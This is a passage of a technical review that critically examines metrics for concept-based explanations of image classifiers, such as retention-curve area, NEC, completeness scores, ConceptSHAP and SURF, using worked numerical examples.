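A representation that kept all its accuracy at every ratio would score 1. In practice, they estimate the area from retention measured at six or eight ratios. The table shows how many concepts remain at each sampled ratio, using their count of (1 − s)M rounded up. The printed formula instead rounds up the number of removed concepts, which often leaves one fewer. The last column gives the share of ratios between 0 and 1 that leave ten concepts or fewer, which is 10/M.

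| Library | Concepts left at the sampled ratios | Ratios leaving 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet phrases | 4,751, 476, 48, 24, 15, 5 | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 phrases | 892, 446, 268, 90, 45, 27 | 1.1% |
| CUB-200 phrases | 370, 185, 111, 37, 4, 2 | 2.7% |
| Visual concepts | 200, 180, 140, 100, 60, 20, 10, 4 | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 phrases | 143, 72, 43, 15, 8, 5 | 7.0% |

For the ImageNet phrases, every ratio from 0 to 0.9 leaves at least 476 concepts. Because retention falls as the ratio rises, at least nine tenths of the area comes from explanations with 476 concepts or more. On CIFAR-100, even the sparsest setting leaves 27 concepts per image, so the score does not cover short explanations.

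Shen and colleagues don't specify how they fill in the curve between the sampled ratios. If they join the points with straight lines, the ImageNet area is a weighted sum of six measurements. The measurements with 4,751 and 476 concepts have weights of 0.45 and 0.495, and the one with five concepts has a weight of 0.001. If a network's retention at five concepts fell from 90% to 30%, its IIS would fall by only 0.0006.

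### Two curves with nearly the same area

Suppose model A retains 0.98 of its accuracy at every ratio up to 0.9, after which its retention falls in a straight line to 0.30 at a ratio of 1. Model B retains 0.95 up to 0.9 and then falls to 0.90. The areas are

A: 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × (0.98 + 0.30)/2 = 0.946

B: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × (0.95 + 0.90)/2 ≈ 0.948.

The scores are almost equal, although B retains three times as much at the sparse end. With 48 concepts from the ImageNet phrases, A retains about 37% and B about 90%. If B's flat section were at 0.945 instead of 0.95, its area would be 0.943 and A would rank higher on the IIS, even though A does only slightly better with hundreds of concepts and B does far better with few enough to read.

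The choice of horizontal axis causes this. One could instead average retention over a logarithmic scale, where going from 4,751 concepts to 475 counts as much as going from 475 to 48. Between 4,751 and 5 concepts, the averages would be about 0.63 for A and 0.92 for B. This scale also involves a judgement about which explanations matter, but it gives short ones much more influence.

An IIS can also rise when a library gets worse. For example, a library of 200 concepts might have an IIS of 0.80 and an accuracy retention of 0.95 when all 200 are active. If someone adds 1,800 phrases whose scores are always close to zero, the rule removes these first, so all 200 original concepts stay active up to a ratio of 0.9. The new IIS is about 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.935, though the network and the useful concepts haven't changed. Scores from libraries of different sizes are therefore not comparable.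 Shen and colleagues mostly compare networks on the same library, which avoids this problem but not the small weight on short explanations.

### The Number of Effective Concepts

Srivastava and colleagues limit the classifier's weights instead of the scores. Their Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) is the number of non-zero weights in the final classifier divided by the number of classes. If three classes use three, five and seven concepts, the NEC is 5. Because the NEC is an average, some classes can use more concepts than the stated limit.

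To reach a target NEC, they train the classifier with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. They repeat the training with 50 penalty strengths, take the version whose NEC is closest to the target, and delete its smallest weights until it matches the target. They report accuracy at an NEC of 5, which they consider few enough concepts for a user to inspect, and the average accuracy across NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

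The table compares concept layers built on a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy at an NEC of 5 and the second is the average over the six levels. VLG-CBM is Srivastava and colleagues' own method, which uses an object detector to label concepts. LF-CBM learns its concept vectors from CLIP's scores, and LM4CV searches for a compact set of concepts.

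| Concept layer | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 18.04 / 39.63 | 29.52 / 47.21 | 25.37 / 40.13 | 67.55 / 77.45 |
| LM4CV | 3.77 / 26.65 | 14.64 / 36.70 | 3.63 / 15.25 | 53.72 / 69.02 |
| LaBo | 24.27 / 45.53 | 44.82 / 55.18 | 41.97 / 59.27 | 78.69 / 82.05 |
| LF-CBM | 52.88 / 62.24 | 56.52 / 62.24 | 31.35 / 52.70 | 84.05 / 85.43 |
| VLG-CBM | 59.74 / 62.70 | 65.73 / 66.48 | 60.38 / 66.03 | 88.55 / 88.63 |

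On ImageNet, random directions reach 18.04% accuracy with five concepts per class, against 59.74% for VLG-CBM. The choice of levels also matters, since VLG-CBM leads LF-CBM by almost seven points at an NEC of 5 but by less than half a point on the average across levels. Shen and colleagues contrast their area with this average, but an average over evenly spaced levels is roughly an area divided by the width of the range. The important difference is the range, because the average covers 5 to 30 concepts per class, while most of the IIS for ImageNet phrases comes from hundreds or thousands of concepts per image.

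Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a low NEC keeps a meaningless concept layer from reaching high accuracy, but one of their results is an exception. They tested a ResNet-18 trained on the bird photographs, which classifies 76.70% of them correctly without a bottleneck. The table shows the accuracy it retained with five concepts per class.

| Concept layer | Accuracy | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
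| VLG-CBM | 75.79% | 98.8% |
| 512 random directions | 68.91% | 89.8% |
| LF-CBM | 53.51% | 69.8% |

Random directions retained nearly 90% of the network's accuracy and beat a layer of named concepts by 15 points. This may be because each of the 200 species can use a different five of the 512 directions. The network had also learned to separate these species, so even random directions through its representation may distinguish many of them. VLG-CBM retained 98.8%, but its concepts added only about seven accuracy points over random directions.

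A low NEC removes the problem of many small contributions. On the bird photographs, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class, which changed 0.12% of predictions for VLG-CBM, 49.21% for LF-CBM, 81.40% for LaBo and 98.34% for LM4CV. VLG-CBM had a large advantage because it already had an NEC of 5, while the others had no limit. The test shows that the top five concepts from an unrestricted classifier often can't account for its decision.

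Limiting the weights doesn't make the remaining concepts correct or informative. When Srivastava and colleagues applied the same limit to the other methods, they still found concepts that didn't match the picture. For the brightly coloured bird, LF-CBM's largest contribution came from the absence of "a brown and white color scheme", which rules out some species but describes little about the bird. Without a limit, 23% of the top-five contributions in LF-CBM came from absent concepts, compared with 0.56% in VLG-CBM.

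### Sparse coding

Another way to choose a few concepts for an image is sparse coding, the kind of search that gave Gong and colleagues their concept scores. With C as the matrix of concept vectors, it looks for a short list of concepts by finding the weights z that minimise

‖x − Cz‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights. A larger λ leads to a shorter list. Testing every possible list would take too long, so researchers use approximations such as orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one concept at a time. It picks the concept whose vector is most closely aligned with x, finds the best weight for it, and subtracts the weighted vector from x. It then picks the concept most closely aligned with the remainder, recalculates the weights of all the chosen concepts, and repeats until it reaches the limit or the remainder is small.

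Matching pursuit avoids selecting two near-synonyms. Suppose "long beak" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "long bill" has (0.96, 0, 0.28) and "striped" has (0, 1, 0). For the representation (3, 2, 0), their scores are 3, 2.88 and 2, so selecting the two highest-scoring concepts would give "long beak" and "long bill" and leave out "striped". Matching pursuit also starts with "long beak", with a weight of 3. Subtracting this leaves (0, 2, 0), which is aligned with "striped" and at right angles to "long bill". It therefore selects "striped" next, and the two concepts reconstruct the representation exactly.

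Concepts that reconstruct a representation well may not describe the image usefully, because the largest part of the representation may come from a grassy background that is little help in identifying the class. The chosen concepts can also contradict one another. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, point out that sparse coding may select both "animal" and "vehicle" for a photograph of a cat. They arrange the concepts in a tree, with general categories at the top and classes at the bottom, and allow only concepts that form a path down the tree. Their search moves from each category only to its subcategories, and keeps several candidate paths in case an early choice was wrong.

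Each concept vector in their method is the difference between a category and the one above it. The step from "bear" to "polar bear", for example, might stand for white fur. The differences along a path down the category tree add up to the vector for the class at its end. The limit on concepts matches the depth of the tree, which is 5 for CIFAR-100, 14 for ImageNet, and 4 for Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

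On CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, the path-based method had similar classification accuracy to the other interpretable methods, but the concepts it selected matched the correct path more closely. Classifiers with the same cap on concepts and similar accuracy can therefore differ in whether they pick the right concepts. On ImageNet, with few training images per class, the path-based method did better on both accuracy and concept selection.

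However, the method gives limited evidence that a representation can be described without naming the answer. Nguyen and colleagues compute the vector for each class by averaging the CLIP representations of photographs with that label, and build the higher categories from those averages. The last concept on a path therefore points towards a particular class, so a classifier that recovers the whole path has effectively identified the class. That concept may also include whatever else the photographs of the class have in common, such as ice in pictures of polar bears.

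### Five per image, five per class or five in all

The table shows what a cap of five allows with the 4,751 ImageNet phrases. The per-class figure is an average, as in the NEC.

| Where the cap applies | Active scores for one image | Weights for one class | Concepts in use across the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image | 5 | up to 4,751 | up to 4,751 |
| Each class | up to 4,751 | 5 | up to 4,751 |
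| Whole library | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A cap on the number of concepts per image helps explain why a network classified one photograph as a zebra. If the cap is five, five scores determine the classification, and the reader needs only those scores and their weights. The cap doesn't provide a short description of zebras in general, because another zebra photograph may activate five different concepts.

With a cap per class, a reader can see an average of five concepts that the classifier associates with each class. Comparing two classes takes about ten concepts. But the classifier picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 classes, and because different classes use different concepts, fully explaining one decision could involve the whole library.

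A cap on the size of the library is by far the strictest. LM4CV connects every concept to every class, so at an NEC of 5 it had only five concepts to distinguish all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its accuracy was 3.77%. Random directions reached 18.04% at the same NEC because the classifier could choose from 4,096 of them. Some of LM4CV's low accuracy therefore comes from the cap applying to its whole library, and the comparison is weak evidence of how good its concepts were.

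The caps also differ in how far they restrict meaningless concepts. With only five random directions in total, a classifier has five numbers per image, and the random-projection theorem's error bound for a 512-dimensional representation falls by only about 1%. A cap per class is looser, as the ResNet-18 result shows. With a cap per image, which concepts survive also carries information. There are about 20 quadrillion ways to choose five phrases out of 4,751, and the classifier has to distinguish only 1,000 classes. A linear classifier can't use every pattern, but it can learn that certain phrases tend to survive for zebras, whatever those phrases mean. To test whether the meaning of the phrases matters at five concepts per image, researchers would have to apply the same cut-off to a random library of the same size.

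## Turning two accuracies into a score

The retention rate of Shen and colleagues and the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues are both ratios of two accuracies, but they can differ greatly for the same network and concepts.

### The two formulas

At a given sparsity ratio, Shen and colleagues define the accuracy retention rate as

ARR = A_concepts / A_raw.

A_raw is the accuracy of a linear classifier on the representation, and A_concepts is the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the concept scores that remain after the cut-off.

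Yeh and colleagues split the network into an early part, which computes a representation, and its remaining layers, h, which turn that representation into a prediction. Their decoder, g, takes the concept scores v and outputs a substitute representation, which h then classifies. The completeness score is

η = (A_best − a) / (A_network − a).

A_network is the network's accuracy, A_best is the highest accuracy that h(g(v)) can reach over all choices of g, and a is the accuracy of random guessing.

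| | ARR | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of guessing | Left in | Subtracted from both accuracies |
| Final classification | New classifier | The network's own layers, h |
| Decoder | Linear | Neural network with 500 hidden units |
| Concept scores | One per concept for the whole image | One per concept for each part of the input |
| Target | True label | True label |

Nobody can try every possible g, so Yeh and colleagues train one and use its accuracy. If the training goes badly, the measured score will be too low even for a perfect set of concepts.

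### Subtracting chance

Suppose a task has two equally common classes, and a classifier is right 90% of the time from the representation and 60% of the time from the concept scores. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the classifier beats guessing by 40 percentage points with the representation and by 10 with the concept scores. The corrected score is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The plain ratio, 0.60/0.90 or about 0.67, overstates how much of the network's ability the concepts retain because it includes the accuracy that guessing would achieve.

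For the same two accuracies, the losses under the two formulas are related by

1 − η = (1 − ARR) × A_raw / (A_raw − a).

In the example, the factor on the right is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, which raises a loss of one third to three quarters. The factor is large when the network is barely better than guessing and close to 1 when guessing is much less accurate than the network. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a guess is right 0.1% of the time, and the correction lowers ViT-B's 97.42% by less than 0.01 points. On CIFAR-10, a guess is right 10% of the time, so for a network with 90% accuracy the correction makes the loss one eighth larger.

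This helps to explain a result from Shen and colleagues, who tracked a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B through training on ImageNet. The area under the retention curve was high at the very start, when the networks could hardly classify anything, and later rose along with accuracy. Shen and colleagues attribute the high early values to both accuracies being similarly low. If a network gets 60 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images right and its concept scores get 55 right, the plain ratio is 92%. Guessing would get about 50 right, so the corrected score is only 50%. That score is also unreliable, because luck could easily add or remove five correct answers.

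Subtracting chance doesn't remove the whole effect, though. Early in training, a network might reach 5% accuracy, which is 50 times better than guessing. If its concept scores reach 4.8%, both formulas give about 96%. The network may have learned only a few coarse distinctions, such as blue versus green backgrounds, which a few hundred concept vectors could easily preserve. Shen and colleagues say that the early values don't affect the use of their score on fully trained networks. The ImageNet figures support this claim as far as chance is concerned.

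When some classes are more common than others, the corrected score depends on which guessing baseline is used. Suppose there are two classes, 90% of the images belong to one of them, and a classifier gets 95% accuracy from the representation and 90% from the concept scores. A coin flip would be right half the time, which makes the corrected score 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. Always choosing the common class would be right 90% of the time, which makes the score zero. The second baseline seems better here, since a classifier could reach 90% without using the concepts.

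### Reusing the network's own layers

Yeh and colleagues give two reasons for keeping h instead of training a new classifier. The score then depends on the particular network they want to explain, and they only have to train g, which takes less computation than training a replacement for the later layers.

Their coin-flip example, in which the network outputs whether the number of heads is odd (the XOR of the flips), shows what h can contribute. With one flip missing, completeness is 0, while the plain ratio would still be 0.5. With all the flips present, g can pass them on and h computes the answer. A new linear classifier can't do this, and with two flips it gets at most three of the four combinations right. The raw representation here also consists of the two flips, so a linear classifier trained on it has the same limit. The ARR would therefore be 100%, even though both classifiers fail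 a task the network performs perfectly. This is unlikely to matter at the last layer of a trained image network, because the network's own final classifier is linear there.

At that last layer, keeping h may also make no difference. If the final layer is a matrix W of class weights and g is linear with matrix G, the class scores are WGv, apart from constants. When the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are classes, and no class's weights are a linear combination of the others', G can be chosen so that WG equals any matrix. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 classes, a trained linear g followed by h could therefore match any new linear classifier.

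If the decoder is a neural network, it can do even more of the classification before h does anything. It can work out from the concept scores that the image shows a zebra and output a typical zebra representation, which h will label correctly. So a high completeness score doesn't show that the original network uses those concepts to reach its answer. Yeh and colleagues, in their 2022 review, still recommend a flexible decoder such as a deep network, because the aim is to find out whether the concept scores contain enough information. Researchers have long disagreed about how much computation probes in general should be allowed to do.

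### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also used completeness to find concepts. Their method learns the concept vectors and the decoder together, so that the network's final layers predict as many labels correctly as possible. It adds a reward for concept vectors close to their best-matching image patches and a penalty for concept vectors that resemble one another.

They first tried it on artificial images where they knew the right answer. There were 15 kinds of shape, in random colours and positions, and each had a 50% chance of appearing in an image. Each image had 15 yes-or-no labels, but these depended only on the first five shapes. One label, for example, was positive when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. A good method should therefore find those five shapes and ignore the other ten.

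Yeh and colleagues compared five methods in a study of 20 graduate students, all with some knowledge of machine learning. The students looked at the ten closest matches for each concept and answered which of the 15 shapes the matches had in common. Each student judged two methods, so eight students judged each one. In the table, "correct" is the average number of the five relevant shapes that a student identified, and "agreed" is the average number of a student's answers that matched the most common answer.

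| Method | Correct (of 5) | Agreed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| k-means clustering | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE (clusters of square patches) | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| ACE (clusters of irregular segments) | 2.75 | 4.75 |

The students agreed on nearly all the concepts, including those from methods that missed two of the five shapes. People can easily recognise a concept that has nothing to do with the labels. The other methods sometimes found the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept, or picked an irrelevant shape.

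This is good evidence that the new method recovers simple concepts that are known to exist. It is weaker evidence about completeness itself, because the method also rewarded coherent concepts and the students didn't judge a version without the completeness objective. Yeh and colleagues built such a version, and its completeness was much lower, but that is expected because the other version was trained to raise that score.

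For a more realistic test, they used Animals with Attributes, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and an Inception-V3 network with 90% accuracy. The method produced 70 concepts, 53 after near-duplicates were removed, and had the highest completeness of the methods tested. One concept matched patches of grass and mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another matched oval heads with large round eyes. Others matched sky or sea, sand, and a grey surface like an asphalt road. Some of the accuracy therefore came from the backgrounds. The score includes this accuracy in full, which is reasonable if the network also relies on backgrounds, but readers can't tell from the score alone that backgrounds contributed to it.

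The last experiment used IMDB film reviews and a small network that classified 90% of them correctly as positive or negative. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. With two balanced classes, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 88.8%, a loss of just over one percentage point. However, the decoder received four scores for each ten-word stretch, so a review with 100 such stretches provided 400 scores, along with their order.

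The phrases closest to the first concept were direct criticism, with words such as "worst" and "awful". The second concept matched milder complaints, the third matched remarks about plots and characters, and the fourth matched praise such as "excellent". To check that the network responded to these concepts, Yeh and colleagues added five matching phrases to the end of every test review. The average prediction, where higher means more positive, moved from 0.516 to 0.103, 0.364, 0.594 and 0.678 for the four concepts in order. Unlike the completeness score, this experiment changes the input and observes the original network. The result would be more convincing with a comparison, because any string of insults would presumably lower the prediction, whether or not it came from a discovered concept.

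Yeh and colleagues also prove that, under very strict assumptions, the directions from principal component analysis maximise a squared-error version of the score. Principal component analysis picks the directions in which the representations vary most, whether or not those directions mean anything to people.

### Dividing the score among concepts

A completeness of 0.97 for four concepts doesn't indicate how much each contributes. Removing them one at a time would not settle it, as the coin flips show. Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Imagine adding the concepts one by one in some order and recording how much each raises the score. A concept's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

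s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S with i) − η(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other concepts, m is the number of concepts, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before concept i. For two coin flips, whichever comes second gets the whole gain of 1, so each flip's average over the two orders is 0.5. Yeh and colleagues call the result ConceptSHAP.

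The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the score among concepts that meets four conditions. The values add up to the total score, interchangeable concepts get equal values, a concept that never changes the score gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two scores are the same weighted sum of the values for each score.

The chance correction makes η start at 0, because with no concepts one can only guess. The values therefore divide the whole score among the concepts. Without the correction, the ratio for the film reviews would start at 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and more than half of the score would not be credited to any concept.

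A low Shapley value can also mean that a concept duplicates another. If "long beak" and "long bill" each give a completeness of 0.6 alone, and still 0.6 together, they split the credit and each gets a value of 0.3.

For the film reviews, the values were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. The mild complaints had the highest value, even though the direct criticism had a much stronger effect on predictions when added to a review. Yeh and colleagues suspect that mild complaints help with negative reviews that contain no outright insults. The four values add up to 0.901, not the 0.97 required by the first condition. Yeh and colleagues estimated the values by regression, which may account for the difference.

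### True labels or the network's answers

Both formulas count how often the decoder gives the true label. Yeh and colleagues say they aim to recover the network's prediction, which differs from the true label whenever the network is wrong. At ViT-B's ARR of 97.42%, the two classifiers could agree on anywhere from 59.08% to 97.92% of all images, depending on how much their mistakes coincide.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) argue for using the network's own answers. In their example of a model that decides on loans, you don't need to know whether an applicant later repays to find out how the applicant's profession affects the decision.

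With this target, they show that the main term of the completeness score has a simple form for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction. If c is the concept and f is the prediction, each coded as +1 or −1, the best accuracy is

½ + ½ × Σ_c |E[f given c]| × P(c).

Suppose 40 of 100 photographs show stripes, and the network answers "zebra" for 36 of those and for 6 of the other 60. The two conditional averages are 0.8 and −0.8, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Always guessing "zebra" for stripes and "not zebra" otherwise achieves this accuracy, because it matches the network on 36 + 54 = 90 photographs. Computing it only requires counting the network's answers, not training a decoder. But if the network answers "not zebra" for 95% of all photographs, even an irrelevant concept reaches at least 0.95, so the choice of baseline is just as important with this target.

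The right target depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why a network rejects certain loans needs the network's actual decisions as the target, including the bad ones. Shen and colleagues want to know how much useful information about the images remains in nameable form, so the true label suits them. Yeh and colleagues also mention a version without a network, which measures how well the concepts alone predict a dataset's labels.

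When true labels are used, concepts can also be more accurate than the network, as happened in *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021). The paper studied graph neural networks, which classify whole graphs, such as molecules, or single points within a graph, called nodes. It grouped the nodes' representations with k-means clustering, treated each cluster as a concept, and trained a decision tree to predict the label from the clusters. It calls the tree's accuracy "completeness", but neither divides it by the network's accuracy nor subtracts chance accuracy. The last column below adds the plain ratio of the two accuracies.

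| Dataset | Accuracy from concepts | Network's accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 | 101% |
| BA-Community | 0.678 | 0.990 | 68% |
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.952 | 105% |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.949 | 0.955 | 99% |
| Tree-Grid | 0.965 | 0.957 | 101% |
| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 0.869 | 82% |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 0.967 | 0.899 | 108% |

(The paper's abstract gives an average completeness of 0.753, but these seven figures average 0.891.)

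In BA-Shapes, house-shaped groups of five nodes are attached to a larger random graph, and the network classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house or as part of the random graph. The tree's only input is which of ten clusters a node belongs to, so it gives every node in a cluster the same label. If a cluster contains mostly bottom nodes and the network mislabels a few of them, the tree labels those few correctly.

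A close match between the two accuracies can't show that the concepts represent the network's reasoning well, though Magister and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. In BA-Grid, the tree is always right and the network is wrong 4.8% of the time, so on the same nodes the tree's prediction must differ from the network's wherever the network is wrong. A score above 100% helps someone who wants accurate predictions, but it means the tree misrepresents the network on some nodes.

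The low score for BA-Community seems to come from the clustering rather than the representation, since the network separated the classes well enough for 99% accuracy. The dataset joins two graphs like BA-Shapes and has eight classes. According to Magister and colleagues, the 600 nodes in the random parts belong to only two of these classes but dominate the clusters, leaving too few clusters for the other six.

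Mutagenicity is a dataset of molecules in two classes, so always choosing the more common class is right at least half the time. Magister and colleagues write that the concepts describe 71.3% of this dataset, but subtracting a baseline of 50% from both accuracies gives a corrected score of 0.213/0.369, or about 0.58.

### When random concepts look faithful

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, criticise the decoder in the completeness score. In their view, the decoder represents the work a reader must do to get from the explanation to the network's answer. If that step takes a neural network with about a million trained weights, they argue, the explanation has only moved the difficulty into the decoder. They also object that the decoder ignores the importance values shown to the reader, and that accuracy depends only on the top class and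 so does not measure errors in the other classes.

Their alternative, called SURF (for Surrogate Faithfulness), computes the score of class i as

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik s_ik,

where s_ik is the score of the class's k-th concept and α_ik is its stated importance. It trains nothing. SURF then compares the result with the network's own output in two ways. One is the average difference between the raw class scores. The other is the share of probability that one would have to move between classes to turn one set of predictions into the other. If the network gives a zebra 0.9 and a horse 0.1, and the explanation leads to 0.6 and 0.4, this probability error is 0.3.

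Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations of known quality, which they built for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the objects in Caltech-101, a set of photographs with about 100 classes. The network's last layer multiplies the representation by a weight vector for each class. For the first explanation, they took each vector's direction as a concept and its length as the concept's importance, which reproduces the network exactly. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions as well. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step.

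The table shows how often each decoder picked the same top class as the network, followed by the probability error. ICE is another method of finding concepts. Its decoder rebuilds the representation by adding up the concept vectors, each multiplied by its score.

| Explanation | Yeh and colleagues' decoder | ICE's decoder | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.02% / 0.865 | 100% / 0 | 100% / 0 |
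| Random importances | 9.02% / 0.865 | 100% / 0 | 97.5% / 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 97.6% / 0.125 | 3.3% / 0.882 | 1.3% / 0.883 |

Yeh and colleagues' decoder made random concepts look almost perfect and perfect concepts look almost useless. ICE's decoder detected the random directions but not the random importances. Only SURF got worse at both steps, though its top class hardly changed at the first. The ARR uses only accuracy, so it would have missed most of the damage.

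The 9% for perfect concepts is probably a failure of training. According to the supplement to the 2025 preprint of *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, each class has one concept, and the decoder turns that concept's score s into a full representation, from which the last layer computes the class's score. A decoder can do this without error by multiplying s by a vector u whose dot product with every class's direction is 1. Such a vector exists unless some class's direction is a combination of the others', which is unlikely with about 100 directions in 2,048 dimensions. The neural network could represent this decoder, but training evidently didn't produce it. Since the completeness score is defined by the best possible decoder, the true completeness of these concepts is at least 1.

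The test also differs from the original method, in which the decoder receives the scores of all the concepts at once. The result for random concepts depends on what the decoder is trained to match. When Kumar and Ahuja trained it to match the raw class scores instead of the class probabilities, it agreed with the network on about 6% of images in all three cases. The experiment shows that a trained decoder can produce badly misleading scores, but it does not show that this usually happens.

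A simpler decoder would not be enough to prevent this. The two decoders that rejected random directions had no trained weights, whereas the linear classifiers that Schmalwasser et al. and Tapli et al. trained on random concepts did very well. The classifier behind the ARR is as simple as Kumar and Ahuja require, but it learns its weights from the concept scores and can therefore adapt to meaningless ones. SURF avoids this problem because it has to use the explanation as given.

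Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that discover concepts without labels, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Same top class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO (directions of greatest variation) | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT (repeated matrix factorization) | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE (matrix factorization) | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD (concepts with several dimensions) | 99.4% | 0.426 |
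| HU-MCD (the same, from image segments) | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

Four methods matched the network's top class about 99% of the time, but their probability errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.628. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

That verdict is somewhat harsh on methods whose importances were never meant as multipliers. Yeh and colleagues' Shapley values are shares of a completeness score, so a concept whose presence counts against a class can have a positive share, even though SURF would need a negative weight for it. ICE's importances are the fractions of images for which a concept raises the class score, so they lie between 0 and 1 whatever the scale of the network's weights. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja computed importances directly from the last layer's weights, which suits SURF's formula. Kumar and Ahuja could reply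 that an importance value has no clear purpose if a reader can't use it to work out the prediction.

Comparing outputs directly also works where there is no accuracy to retain. For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, while the network's estimate differed from the true age by 5.14 years. But SURF covers only the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of the representation. Earlier layers are separated from the output by non-linear steps that no fixed weighted sum can reproduce. The completeness score works for these layers because it keeps those steps in h, though it still needs a trained decoder to produce h's input.

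## Retained accuracy and the information bottleneck

Shen and colleagues treat the drop in accuracy from a representation to its concept scores as a measure of "information loss". Under the exact definition of information in information theory, however, concept scores can lose a lot of information without any loss of accuracy.

### What concept scores can hold

The definition starts from uncertainty. If the label Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

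H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

measured in bits. Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and 1,000 equally common classes, as in ImageNet's validation set, have about 9.97 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|S) is the average uncertainty that remains once you know the concept scores S. The mutual information between the scores and the label is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S).

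It is zero if the scores are unrelated to the label, and H(Y) if they determine it.

Let X be the representation from which a researcher computes S. We can add up the information that X and S jointly provide about the label in either order:

I(X;Y) + I(S;Y|X) = I(S;Y) + I(X;Y|S).

The terms with a bar stand for what one variable adds once you know the other. Someone who knows the representation can work out the scores, so the scores add nothing and I(S;Y|X) is zero. This leaves

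I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X;Y|S).

The last term can't be negative, so I(S;Y) is at most I(X;Y), a result called the data processing inequality. It holds for any calculation of S from X, including non-linear ones, such as the cut-off rule, and ones that add random noise. So no concept library can produce scores that contain more information about the label than the representation does.

The two amounts are equal when I(X;Y|S) is zero, meaning the representation adds no information about the label once you know the scores. Statisticians then call the scores sufficient for the label. Sufficiency requires that representations with the same scores also have the same class probabilities. An invertible projection always meets this condition, but one that discards part of the representation may meet it too. In the earlier example where the label depends only on whether x₁ is positive, the projection onto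 (1, 0) discards x₂ and is still sufficient, while the projection onto (1, 1) is not. Yeh and colleagues base their completeness score on the same idea, assuming that a complete set of concept scores is sufficient for the network's prediction.

Retained accuracy similarly can't exceed 100% if the classifiers on the scores and on the representation are both the best possible, because any classifier that works on the scores can also work on the representation by computing the scores first. Ratios above 100%, like several of those for graph networks, show that the classifier on the representation was not the best possible.

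### Two concepts with 90% accuracy

Suppose we have two candidate concept scores for a set of photographs, half of zebras and half of horses. Score A always points to one of the animals and is wrong on 10% of the photographs. Score B is missing for 20% of the photographs and always right on the others. Someone using B has to guess when it is missing and will guess right half the time, so both scores allow 90% accuracy.

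Their information about the label is quite different:

A: 1 − (−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

B: 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.80 bits.

Every answer is a little doubtful with A, while with B you know exactly which answers to doubt. For two equally common classes, any scores whose best possible accuracy is 90% carry between 0.53 bits, as in A, and 0.80 bits, as in B.

Filling in each missing value of B with a coin flip turns B into a score like A. Accuracy is still 90%, so the retention rate for this step is 100%, but a third of the information is lost. A retention rate of 100% therefore doesn't show that concept scores are sufficient.

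Accuracy and information can also rank scores in opposite orders. A score that is missing 30% of the time and otherwise right allows only 85% accuracy but carries 0.70 bits, more than A. Which score is better depends on whether the user can make use of a missing value, for example by ordering another test. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) compares these two criteria for two-class classifiers, including ones that may decline to answer.

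Accuracy constrains the amount of information less tightly when there are more classes. ViT-B's representation gives 80.58% accuracy on ImageNet, and its concept scores give 78.50%. If both classifiers were the best possible, the representation could hold from 7.3 to 9.6 bits about the label and the scores from 7.1 to 9.5, so the share of information retained could be anywhere from 74% to very close to 100%. The true share is probably well above 74%, since a share that low would require a peculiar pattern of errors, but the accuracy retention rate of 97.42% doesn't determine it.

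### The bottleneck objective

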